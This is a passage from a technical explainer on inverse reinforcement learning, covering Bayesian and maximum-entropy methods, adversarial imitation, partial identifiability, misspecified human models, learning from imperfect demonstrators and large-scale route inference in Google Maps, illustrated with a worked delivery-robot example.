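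In a second test, one of the researchers drove a simulated car on a motorway for two minutes in each of five styles. One style avoided collisions and another hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced all five, as far as the researchers could judge by watching. It gave collisions a weight of −0.08 for the first of these styles and +0.23 for the second. The method learns whatever driving it is shown, good or bad.

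Imperfect demonstrators cause a different problem. Suppose a person takes the dirt route on 19 trips out of 20 and the grass route once, averaging 7.85 moves and 0.15 grass cells per trip. No single route has those averages, so the robot can match them only by sometimes crossing the grass. With only two routes, one mixture matches the averages, but with hundreds, many do, and the algorithm gives no principle for choosing between them.

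### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), stopped looking for a single answer. Their algorithm computes a posterior over reward functions, using the same updating rule as in the previous section. The human model is a Boltzmann model of single actions:

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α · Q*(s, a, R))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Q* is the total future reward, under R, of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, and α has the same role as β. A mistake by the person makes the true reward less probable but doesn't rule it out, and the method doesn't require knowing what the person would do in states they never visited.

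For the delivery robot, suppose that the grass weight is either −2 or −0.5, with equal probability, and that β is 1. If it is −2, the person takes the dirt route with probability 0.95, as before. If it is −0.5, the grass route scores −6.5 against −8 for dirt, and the probability is only 0.18. After one demonstration of the dirt route, the probability that the weight is −2 becomes

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.18) = 0.84

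The demonstration is informative because the person took three extra moves to avoid the grass. If the dirt route had also taken 5 moves, both candidates would have predicted it, and the probability would have risen only from 0.50 to 0.55. Engineers who can choose where to record demonstrations should look for places where the features conflict.

To act on this posterior, the robot can follow the policy that is optimal for the average reward function. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this policy has the smallest expected loss. Here the demonstration moves the average grass weight from −1.25 to −1.76. On a new field with a dirt route of 10 moves and a grass route of 5 moves and 3 grass cells, a robot using −1.25 would cross the grass, while one using −1.76 would keep to the dirt, which is also the better route under the true weight of −2. Planning with the average reward gives the best average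 result over the candidates, but it does not aim to avoid the worst result.

Ramachandran and Amir also show that, when the person's policy is fully known and optimal, Ng and Russell's program returns the single most probable reward under a starting assumption that strongly favours rewards near zero. The Bayesian version makes this assumption explicit and lets the engineer change it. For a task with a few goals, for example, the engineer can choose starting probabilities that favour rewards that are low in most states and high in a few. In simulated adventure games, assuming that similar situations have related rewards brought the inferred rewards closer to the true ones.

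To compare the two methods, Ramachandran and Amir generated random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect demonstrator. One had stopped learning shortly before reaching the best policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method came substantially closer to the true rewards and produced better policies. Ng and Russell's algorithm was at a disadvantage because it assumes a perfect demonstrator, but real demonstrators are imperfect too. The Bayesian method takes a lot of computation because the average has no simple formula. The algorithm estimates it by sampling thousands of reward functions and checking at each one whether the best policy has changed.

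Applying the Boltzmann model to one action at a time causes a less obvious fault. Suppose three equally good routes lead from a fork, where the left path is a single route and the right path splits into two further on. Left and right lead to equally good outcomes, so the model gives each a probability of 50%, which leaves 25% for each of the two routes on the right. A person with no preference might well use all three routes equally often. If they did, an algorithm using this model would infer from the left route's one-third share that it is worse by 0.69 points at β = 1, a difference due entirely to where the paths divide.

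### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Ziebart and colleagues repaired this fault by giving probabilities to whole routes. They started from Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the feature totals match, and dealt with the surplus of solutions by choosing the distribution over routes with the highest entropy, which again adds no other assumptions about the person:

maximize −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃

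Here ζ is a route, f(ζ) is its list of feature totals and f̃ is the average list in the demonstrations. Where actions have certain outcomes, the solution is

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z

where θ is the list of reward weights and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Boltzmann model of the previous section, applied to whole trajectories and with β absorbed into the weights. Routes with equal rewards now have equal probabilities, wherever the paths divide.

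Fitting the weights is simple in principle. The algorithm starts with a guess and repeatedly moves the weights in the direction of

demonstrated feature totals − feature totals the model expects

If the starting guess is −1 for each move and −0.5 for each grass cell, the model gives the grass route a probability of 0.82. The expected counts are then 0.82 × 3 = 2.45 grass cells and 5.55 moves. The demonstration has 0 grass cells and 8 moves, so the differences are −2.45 for grass and +2.45 for moves. Adding one tenth of each difference to its weight changes the grass weight from −0.5 to about −0.75 and the move weight from −1 to about −0.75. This single step raises the probability of the dirt route from 0.18 to 0.49.

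With only this demonstration, the steps would never end. To match a total of exactly 0 grass cells, the model must give the dirt route a probability of 1, which no finite weights can do. In practice, engineers add a penalty on large weights or collect more varied demonstrations. The imperfect person who took the dirt route on 19 trips out of 20 provides more useful data. With the move weight fixed at −1, the totals match when the grass weight is −1.98, almost exactly the true value. Under this human model, the strength of the preference can be inferred from how often the person makes a mistake. If the move weight can also vary, other pairs of weights fit equally well. This is an example of partial identifiability, which the next section covers.

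When outcomes are certain, the search has no false peaks, so climbing uphill leads towards the best fit. At the best fit the feature totals match, so the method keeps Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee. It also doesn't have to list the routes, whose number grows exponentially with their length. Instead, one pass backwards from the possible end points gives the probability of each action in each state, and one pass forwards from the start gives the expected number of visits to each state.

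When outcomes are partly random, the 2008 algorithm assumes, as an approximation, that chance has only a limited effect on behaviour. A successor, maximum causal entropy IRL, avoids this assumption by counting only the randomness in the person's choices, not in their consequences. By 2022, it was the most popular formulation of IRL, according to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

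### Taxi routes and helicopter flight

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whom they tracked for 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The map had over 300,000 road segments. The features were 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. The researchers fitted one set of weights for all the drivers on a fifth of the usable trips, and then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips from their start and end points.

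| Method | Average share of the route predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, no learning | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann model of single actions, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Boltzmann model of single actions, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum-margin planning looks for weights that make the demonstrated route beat every alternative by a margin, which is difficult when drivers are inconsistent. The maximum-entropy method's lead was statistically significant on every measure, but it was small on route prediction, where assuming that drivers take the fastest route was already right for 72% of the distance. Its advantage was larger in the probabilities it assigned to routes. On average, it gave the routes that drivers took nearly three times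 the probability that the single-action model gave them. These probabilities matter for uses such as guessing a driver's destination from the first part of a trip, which the researchers also tried.

The experiment shows that an inferred reward can predict behaviour on trips it was not fitted to. Nobody knew the drivers' true objective, so the experiment can't show that the inferred reward matched it. It also can't show that passengers would have wanted the same routes.

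Helicopter aerobatics is the best-known early success of learning from demonstrations, although it relied only partly on IRL. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, wanted a model helicopter to perform flips, rolls and two kinds of "funnel", a circle flown with the helicopter steeply tilted. Their reward function had 24 features, mostly squared deviations from the intended flight path and squared control inputs. They recorded a pilot and ran Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, but its intermediate weights often produced controllers that were unsafe to fly.

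They therefore set the weights by hand, loosely following the algorithm by comparing the helicopter with the pilot and adjusting the weights of the features that differed most. After about an hour of tuning, for example, their controller could flip indefinitely in simulation but oscillated on the real helicopter. They increased the penalty on rapid control changes because the pilot's flips did not oscillate. The helicopter became the first to complete these four manoeuvres autonomously. When it flew the funnel with its tail towards the centre, it stayed within an average error of 1.5 metres over twelve circuits. Expert pilots could hold that accuracy for one or two circuits at most. The unsafe weights could arise because the algorithm's guarantee covers only the final policy, not the rewards tried on the way.

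By 2010, Abbeel, Coates and Ng were inferring a flight path instead of a reward. They treated each demonstration as a noisy version of one intended path, flown at a slightly different pace, and estimated that path. They then wrote a reward that penalised deviations from it, and found that a wide range of penalty weights worked. For some manoeuvres they also supplied facts an instructor might tell a student, for example that a good flip stays in one place.

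On the first autonomous run of a full airshow, the average position error was 3.29 metres. It fell to 1.75 metres after the team used data from the helicopter's own flights to improve their model of how it flies. In stationary rolls, the helicopter's position varied by about 2.3 metres, compared with 4.6 metres in their earlier work with a hand-specified path. Every hand-written path had failed for the "tic-toc", a manoeuvre in which the helicopter swings like an upside-down pendulum, but the inferred path worked at the first attempt. The pilot agreed that the helicopter flew better than his own demonstrations. This was possible because he made different mistakes each time and combining several flights largely removed them, though a mistake he made on every flight would have become part of the path.

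### Networks in place of hand-chosen features

All of these tests relied on hand-chosen features. When those features can't fully describe what the demonstrator wanted, matching their totals no longer guarantees similar behaviour. Researchers tried replacing the weighted sum with a neural network that computes the reward from raw observations, but each change to the network still required another round of reinforcement learning.

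Adversarial methods replace both the feature list and the repeated rounds. They build on an idea that the essay *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* points out in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. In each round, one part of the algorithm finds a way to distinguish the demonstrator from the policies produced so far, and the other looks for a policy that can't be distinguished from the demonstrator.

Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains two neural networks. The discriminator learns to tell the demonstrator's states and actions from the agent's. The other network, the agent's policy, receives more reward when the discriminator rates its behaviour as more likely to be the demonstrator's. Training alternates between the two networks and doesn't have to finish one before switching to the other.

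The mathematical basis is a result about what IRL followed by reinforcement learning achieves. Ho and Ermon prove that if any reward function is allowed and nothing favours one over another, the resulting policy visits every combination of state and action exactly as often as the demonstrator does. One can therefore aim for matching visits directly and leave out the reward. An exact match would be a mistake with limited data, because it would forbid anything the demonstrator happened not to do while being recorded. GAIL instead minimizes

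D(ρ_π, ρ_E) − λH(π)

where ρ_π and ρ_E are the visit frequencies of the agent and the demonstrator, D is a smooth measure of the difference between them (the Jensen–Shannon divergence), and H(π) is the causal entropy of the policy, which favours keeping its choices varied. Ho and Ermon report that GAIL beat competing methods by a wide margin at imitating complex simulated movements. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a paper on imitation with several interacting agents, still presents the method in this form.

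*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* notes that GAIL produces a policy but no reusable reward. Once the imitation is perfect, the discriminator performs no better than chance, and its output no longer distinguishes good actions from bad ones. GAIL is therefore closer to plain imitation than to IRL, although it handles accumulating errors better than plain imitation does because the agent practises in the environment and the discriminator scores the states the agent reaches.

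Fu, Luo and Levine changed the discriminator so that a reward could be recovered from it. Toussaint sets out the formula for their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL):

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step from state s to s′ came from the demonstrator, and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent would take action a in state s. The function f has two parts, g and h, each computed by a network. During training, g comes to represent the reward for the step itself, and h the value of being in a state.

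For the delivery robot, h would be high close to the drop-off point, so a step in that direction raises f even if the step itself has no reward. Without the split, this progress towards the goal would be mixed into the reward and mislead the robot on a field with a different drop-off point. An engineer who wants to reuse the reward keeps g and discards h. But g is a network instead of a short list of weights, so the engineer can no longer see at a glance that it rewards the robot for every move.

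## What demonstrations leave open and what happens when the demonstrator errs

On the delivery robot's training field, the true weights of −1 for a move and −2 for a grass cell put the dirt route 3 points ahead of the grass route. If an algorithm instead infers weights of 0 and −1, the dirt route still leads by 3 points, so a Boltzmann-rational person would choose it equally often under either set of weights. No number of demonstrations on this field can distinguish the two sets.

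The difference shows on a new field, where the robot can take 12 moves without touching grass or 4 moves with 3 grass cells.

| Weights (move, grass) | Training field: dirt | Training field: grass | New field: dirt | New field: grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −2 (true) | −8 | −11 | −12 | −10 |
| 0, −1 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |

On the new field, the true weights favour the grass route by 2 points, but the inferred weights send the robot the long way round. On the training field, the grass route saves 3 moves but crosses 3 grass cells. The dirt route therefore leads by three times the difference between the move weight and the grass weight, and demonstrations there reveal only that difference. Every pair with a move weight 1 higher than its grass weight fits the data. On the new field, these pairs favour the grass if the move weight is below −0.6 and the dirt if it is above. Researchers call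 this partial identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data of one kind fit several different reward functions.

### Changes to a reward that the data cannot reveal

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) works out which changes to a reward function leave each kind of data unchanged. It assumes unlimited data and a correct model of the human, so its results limit what any algorithm can learn from that data.

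One undetectable change is potential shaping. It gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′. Without discounting, the additions along a route sum to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. All routes between the same two states therefore gain the same amount, and the best one stays best. Shaping preserves the best behavior in every environment with the same discount factor, which is why AIRL, the adversarial method described earlier, separates out a term of this form.

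Changing the robot's weights from (−1, −2) to (0, −1) adds 8 points to each route on the training field. On the new field, it adds 12 points to the dirt route but only 7 to the grass route.

Different rewards can also lead to the same demonstrations when outcomes are random. Suppose a step onto a slippery path leaves the robot on dry ground half the time and in a puddle the other half. A reward of −1 for either outcome averages −1, but so does a reward of +9 for dry ground and −11 for the puddle. A demonstrator who maximizes expected return acts the same way under both.

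| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Policy of a perfect demonstrator | Any change that keeps the same best actions |
| Policy of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with known β | Potential shaping; shifting reward between random outcomes while keeping the average |
| Comparisons of whole trajectories, with Boltzmann errors | Potential shaping that gives all starting states the same potential; rewards for steps that no trajectory can reach |
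| Comparisons of fragments of any length, with Boltzmann errors | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Comparisons of fragments of any length, without errors | Always the overall scale; in some environments, any change that keeps single-step rewards in the same order and leaves zero at zero |

Comparisons of fragments can settle more than demonstrations because the engineer can ask about single steps out of context. Oddly, a judge who makes errors can reveal more than one who doesn't. An error-free judge says only which option is better. In the earlier car example, such a judge ranks a safe trip above staying parked and parking above a crash, whether a crash scores −50 or −5,000. Yet driving is worthwhile only if the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six in the first case, and fewer than about one in 500 in the second. If the judge errs with exactly the Boltzmann probabilities, the engineer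 can work out the difference in score between two options from how often the judge picks the worse one.

Skalse and colleagues caution that this advantage depends on the exact form of the errors and on seeing each pair judged many times. An engineer who needs to know how much risk is acceptable should probably ask the judge directly, for example by having them compare staying parked with a gamble that ends in a crash one time in a hundred. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences between such gambles determine the reward except for its scale, a restricted form of potential shaping, and the rewards for unreachable steps.

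### When the ambiguity matters

The ambiguity is harmless if the robot stays in the environment where the person demonstrated and only needs a good policy, because any reward that fits a perfect demonstrator's complete policy there has the same best policies. Most of the other kinds of data also contain enough information to find a good policy, although error-free comparisons do not when outcomes are random. In practice, recordings of a perfect demonstrator cover only the states the demonstrator visited, so they may give little guidance if something pushes the robot off the usual route.

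A change of environment removes the protection. Suppose the robot moves to a path where it lands in the puddle nine times in ten. The reward of −1 for either outcome still averages −1, but the reward of +9 and −11 now averages −9. Other pairs that fit the demonstrations could produce any average. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever two environments differ in the probabilities of the next state, unlimited demonstrations in the first can leave the expected reward in the second completely undetermined. The result requires a reward that may depend on where each step ends, so this ambiguity disappears if the engineer can rule that out.

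*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) measures how much the remaining ambiguity could matter in a given use. The method calculates each policy's loss under the least favourable reward that fits the data, and chooses the policy with the smallest such loss. Suppose the engineer knows that the move weight lies between −1 and 0. On the new field, the robot could then lose up to 2 points by taking the dirt route and up to 3 by taking the grass route, so if it has to commit to one route, it takes the dirt. This is the wrong choice under the true weights, but the engineer knew beforehand that the loss could be at most 2 points, and could have collected more data if that was too much. Most methods instead pick one reward that fits the data and treat it as the true one, which gives the engineer no such limit on the loss.

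### More environments and more demonstrators

Watching the same person on a second field can remove the ambiguity. At β = 1, a person with the true weights takes the grass route on the new field 88% of the time, which implies that the grass route leads by 2 points there. Together with the dirt route's 3-point lead on the training field, this fixes the weights at −1 per move and −2 per grass cell. If the person never made mistakes, their choices on the two fields would show only that the penalty for a move is between 0.375 and 1 times the penalty for a grass cell.

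Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a small, logarithmic number of environments is enough if the experimenter can choose any rules of movement for a fixed set of states and actions. The demonstrator must act optimally in each environment, and the experimenter recovers the reward up to its units and an added constant. Neither affects behaviour in the endless tasks they study, but in a task that ends on arrival, a constant bonus for every move could give the robot a reason to delay arriving. In practice, experimenters have to choose from the environments available, and Amin and Singh show that picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy.

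Observing different people who share an objective can replace observing one person on different visits. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test for whether two experts are enough to determine the reward up to a constant. The engineer combines the discount factors and next-state probabilities of the two environments into one matrix and calculates its rank, which is the number of independent columns. The two experts are enough if the rank is one less than twice the number of states. Two experts in the same environment can also be enough if one discounts the future more heavily.

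The test always fails when part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does. A bonus for every sunny day would not change anyone's choices, so demonstrations from any number of experts cannot reveal whether it exists. This ambiguity does no harm here, because a delivery robot cannot change the weather either. Engineers often don't need to identify the reward fully, and Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which a reward that fits two experts produces the best policy in a particular third environment.

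### Telling goals from mistakes

Extra environments help only if the engineer knows how the demonstrator's objective relates to their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider what happens without that knowledge. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and any reward function can explain it when paired with a suitable planner.

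Someone who takes the dirt route may dislike grass and choose well, love grass and choose as badly as possible, or want nothing and walk that way regardless. Each explanation can account for what the person would do on every possible field, so watching them on more fields does not rule out any of the three.

One of the paper's examples, a hand of poker, shows how opposite objectives can explain the same action. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants to win money and has worked out the odds. Or perhaps she wants Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and has taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the tens.

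When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner, and they argue that preferring simplicity favours absurd explanations. If a program reproduces somebody's behaviour, a few more lines can make it describe a person who wants nothing and has a planner that outputs that behaviour. A few different lines can make it describe a person whose only goal is to do exactly what they do. Both programs are close to the minimum length, because every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour. Reversing both the reward and the planner also leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little code.

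They argue that a sensible explanation is longer because it has to specify which behaviour is mistaken and by how much. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Somebody has to decide how much of each offer was error, and judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person.

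This last step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. A sensible explanation can be complicated and still be the shortest one. It also contains information absent from the behaviour, but this doesn't make it longer. For example, the laws of physics imply what would have happened under other conditions, which a list of past events doesn't, yet they may still be the shortest way to generate that list.

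The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss. In the usual version of the simplicity rule, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability, so a 10-bit difference would make the shorter explanation about 1,000 times as probable as the longer one. But the argument does not guarantee that the shorter explanation is correct.

A few modest assumptions about people might be enough to infer what they want. If people generally do better than chance at achieving their goals, for example, it is no longer plausible that someone who always avoids grass loves it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that assumptions can solve the problem, and call them "normative" because observation alone cannot supply them. They infer that people must share many of these assumptions, since we often agree about what somebody else wants. An Alignment Forum post, *normative assumptions need not be complex*,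 adds that the assumptions can be much simpler than the person they describe. A short program could extract reasonable goals from a far more complicated brain by relying on facts about how humans work, because it would only need to handle humans.

The reply handles absurd explanations well but not ordinary doubts. The person who gave up on a new desk arrangement after one bad day does better than chance in most of life, but an observer still can't tell whether they prefer the old arrangement or have misjudged the new one. To tell, the observer needs either a more specific assumption about how people learn from bad experiences or a different kind of evidence, such as observations of people pursuing a known objective. Ghosal and colleagues used such observations to measure β, but this approach also requires an assumption.

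### What a wrong human model costs

Any model of human behaviour simple enough to use will be partly wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) states that a complete model would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. The paper derives exact conditions for how far a person's behaviour can depart from each of three standard models (perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy) before the inferred reward is wrong. A companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures the resulting error and concludes that a very mild departure can cause a very large error.

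The training field shows how this can happen. With β = 1 and a move weight of −1, someone who takes the dirt route on 99.9% of trips appears to have a grass weight of −3.3. If they took it on 99.99% of trips, which is fewer than one more trip in a thousand, the weight would appear to be −4.1.

Assuming the wrong discount factor can do even more damage. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.99 is only just willing to give up 1 point now to avoid a loss 500 steps later. The loss must be about 152 points. An algorithm that assumes a discount factor of 0.98 would estimate the loss at about 24,000 points, 160 times too large.

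In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Hong, Bhatia and Dragan also begin with a worst case but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They prove that in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, for any set of demonstrations there is a possible demonstrator who almost matches the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The proof uses a person whose bias affects exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

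They then add an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward weight increases, an action that has become less popular cannot become popular again. Somebody who prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, doesn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

Here c measures how strongly the assumption holds, and the error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Improving the human model therefore lowers the limit on the reward error. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation task in which the assumption fails.

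A linear limit can still be too loose to help. For a person who discounts the future too heavily, Hong and colleagues bound the model error by

2 × number of actions × largest reward × difference in discount factors / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, this comes to 400, which rules out very little.

Their experiments were more encouraging. In grid worlds, they simulated people who underestimated the role of chance or cared too much about immediate rewards. In a version of Lunar Lander, they simulated pilots who misjudged the engines' power or were still learning. In both settings, small errors in the human model produced small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far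 enough sideways. The inferred reward steadily improved as the researchers shifted the assumed model from near-perfect play towards this imitation.

These results are compatible with the more pessimistic theorems because the tests avoided partial identifiability. In each test, the algorithm had to infer a single number, either the value of reaching the goal or the position of the landing pad, and the theory assumes that the data determine the reward uniquely. When a reward has many weights, an error in the human model can distort more of them. Engineers can reduce this risk by inferring only the weights they are unsure of.

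An accurate model of the demonstrator can matter more than the demonstrator's rationality. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares simulated people with various biases and finds that some biases make the reward easier to infer when the algorithm accounts for them. Wrongly modelling everyone as Boltzmann-rational hurt inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a person who looks no more than four steps ahead walks to a reward at the bottom of a grid because they can't see the one at the top. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

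A possible solution is to learn the biases from data as well. Hong and colleagues report that in an earlier attempt, which used demonstrations across similar tasks, this proved difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

### Learning from demonstrators who fall short

An engineer who knows roughly how poor the demonstrations are can rank them. Suppose three people cross a field in 8 moves each, stepping on 3, 2 and 1 grass cells, and somebody ranks their routes in that order from worst to best. A robot that copies the average steps on 2 grass cells. A reward that fits the ranking must penalise grass, so a robot trained on it looks for a route with none, even though nobody demonstrated one.

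T-REX, the method introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), applies this idea with a neural network. It fits a reward under which better-ranked demonstrations score higher, then trains a policy on that reward. Unlike GAIL, it doesn't require a record of the demonstrators' actions. In tests on three simulated robots with demonstrations of limited quality, its policies performed significantly better than the demonstrations on two of them, HalfCheetah and Hopper, in every stage of the test. The method works only if the trend in the ranking continues beyond the best demonstration. For example, if all the demonstrators were timid drivers and the faster ones ranked higher, the learned reward could favor speeding.

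Ranking is no help when the demonstrators are equally poor but good at different things. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask instead for an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. Their method keeps every reward that is consistent with that limit:

best possible return under r − demonstrator's return under r ≤ ε

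where r is the candidate reward and ε is the limit for that demonstrator. A reward has to satisfy this condition for every demonstrator, so the set of possible rewards can only stay the same or shrink as more people contribute.

Suppose one person on the training field takes the grass route and is known to fall at most 4 points short. If the move weight is −1, the grass weight can't be below −2.33, because the mistake would then have lost more than 4 points. A second person takes the dirt route and falls at most 1 point short, so the grass weight can't be above −0.67. The true value of −2 lies between these limits, and the poorer demonstration supplied the lower one. But if the engineer had assumed that the first person fell at most 2 points short, the lower limit would have been −1.67, which excludes the true value.

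Kim and colleagues prove that demonstrations can identify the rewards under which the ideal policy is optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy, as long as the demonstrations together cover enough of the task. Many rewards may fit, including a constant one, so the method selects one that maximizes the gap in total reward between the average demonstrator and a policy known to be worse, such as choosing at random.

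They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that led to other cells. In one version, each simulated demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth knew all 20 and acted optimally. In the other, each knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. The score measures how far the ideal policy's return falls short of the best return under the inferred reward, so 0 is perfect.

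| What the demonstrators know | Method | Score with 1 demonstrator | Score with 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible reward set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different single portal | Feasible reward set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a different single portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

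The maximum-entropy method barely improved when each demonstrator knew only one portal, because it gives high rewards to whatever people do most often, and 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignored any given portal.

A second test used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic problems that required one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool and made a dummy call in place of the others. The researchers trained the model to score responses and checked how often it preferred a fully correct response to one with at most one wrong call. With the feasible-set method, it did so 64% of the time after learning from one demonstrator and 75% after learning from all five. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32%, worse than the 50% a constant reward would achieve. Across the five demonstrators,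 the dummy call was the most common answer for every tool.

The tool-use test measured only how the model scored responses, and the researchers did not train a policy on those scores. The demonstrators in both tests were also programs with clearly defined gaps in skill, whereas real people's gaps are rarely so clear. Setting the limits on how far demonstrators fall short is also difficult, since somebody who can't write down the objective may not know how far a demonstrator fell short of it. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose values and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data, but this requires a separate way to recognise good performance.

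## Learning from demonstrations at scale

The taxi experiment described earlier used about 300,000 road segments and the trips of 25 drivers. Researchers have since applied the same family of methods to the world's road network and to language models. In both cases demonstrations are plentiful, and the main obstacle is the extra computation that IRL needs compared with plain imitation.

### Route planning in Google Maps

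In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) used trips that people made with Google Maps navigation to infer a reward for choosing routes. The road network has about 200 million states, each a road segment. After removing trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual length, they had 110 million trips for fitting the reward and 10 million for testing it. The average drive was 9.7 kilometres long and crossed about 100 segments.

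A reward is more practical here than a copied policy, which would have to handle every possible destination and run at every turn of every requested route. Google can use the reward to score each piece of road once and store the results. A standard search algorithm then finds the best-scoring route between any two points.

The expensive part is fitting the reward. Maximum-entropy IRL has to work out, after every adjustment of the weights, how likely drivers would be to take each possible route. Barnes and colleagues reduced this cost in four ways:

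- They started each calculation from the score of the best route to the destination, which a shortest-path algorithm finds cheaply. This made training 16% faster.
- They considered all possible routes only for the next H segments and assumed that the driver would take the best route from there. With H = 10, training was 70% faster than with ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, and the routes were slightly more accurate.
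- They merged segments that have only one exit and split up complicated junctions, which made training 2.7 times as fast with almost no effect on the routes.
- They divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each one in parallel.

Even so, training the worldwide model took 1.4 years of computing time on a single graphics processor, spread over many processors.

The second shortcut, called Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), also prevents a mathematical failure. Suppose every road leads to two others and every step has reward r. There are 2ⁿ routes of n steps, each with weight exp(rn), so their combined weight is (2eʳ)ⁿ. If r is above −0.69, the combined weight grows with n, and long detours together outweigh the sensible routes. Barnes and colleagues saw training become unstable when rewards came close to zero, and proved that a finite horizon H avoids the problem.

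The rewards tested varied widely in size. A weighted sum of road features had 3,900 parameters across all regions, and a neural network had 144,000. The largest reward added a separate adjustable number for every piece of road, 360 million in all, with a penalty to discourage unnecessary use of them. Some of these numbers corrected errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large bonus that cancelled the error.

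The table gives the share of test trips in nine metropolitan areas on which the highest-scoring route matched the driven route exactly.

| Method | Cars | Mopeds and scooters |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-set penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Maximum-margin planning, weighted sum | 42.4% | 46.9% |
| Maximum entropy, weighted sum | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| Maximum entropy, largest reward | 50.1% | 54.9% |
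| RHIP, weighted sum | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| RHIP, largest reward | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Worldwide, RHIP with the largest reward model raised the share of proposed car routes that exactly matched the driven route from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16% over the hand-set penalties. The average overlap between proposed and driven car routes rose less, from 69% to 72%. For mopeds and scooters, the relative gain in exact matches was about 24%, but only in the nine test areas.

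Most of the improvement came from inferring a reward at all and from giving it more parameters. RHIP beat the next-best IRL method by only about 0.2 percentage points. Barnes and colleagues call this difference significant, but the p-values were 0.051 for cars and 0.122 for two-wheelers, both above the usual 0.05 threshold. The parameters fitted to individual roads also cannot transfer to roads without trips, and rewards fitted in one region did worse in others.

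Matching these trips is also imperfect evidence of what drivers want, because drivers were using navigation during them and many probably took the route the app suggested. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that, even after careful filtering, the model will learn some rewards that do not reflect people's true preferences.
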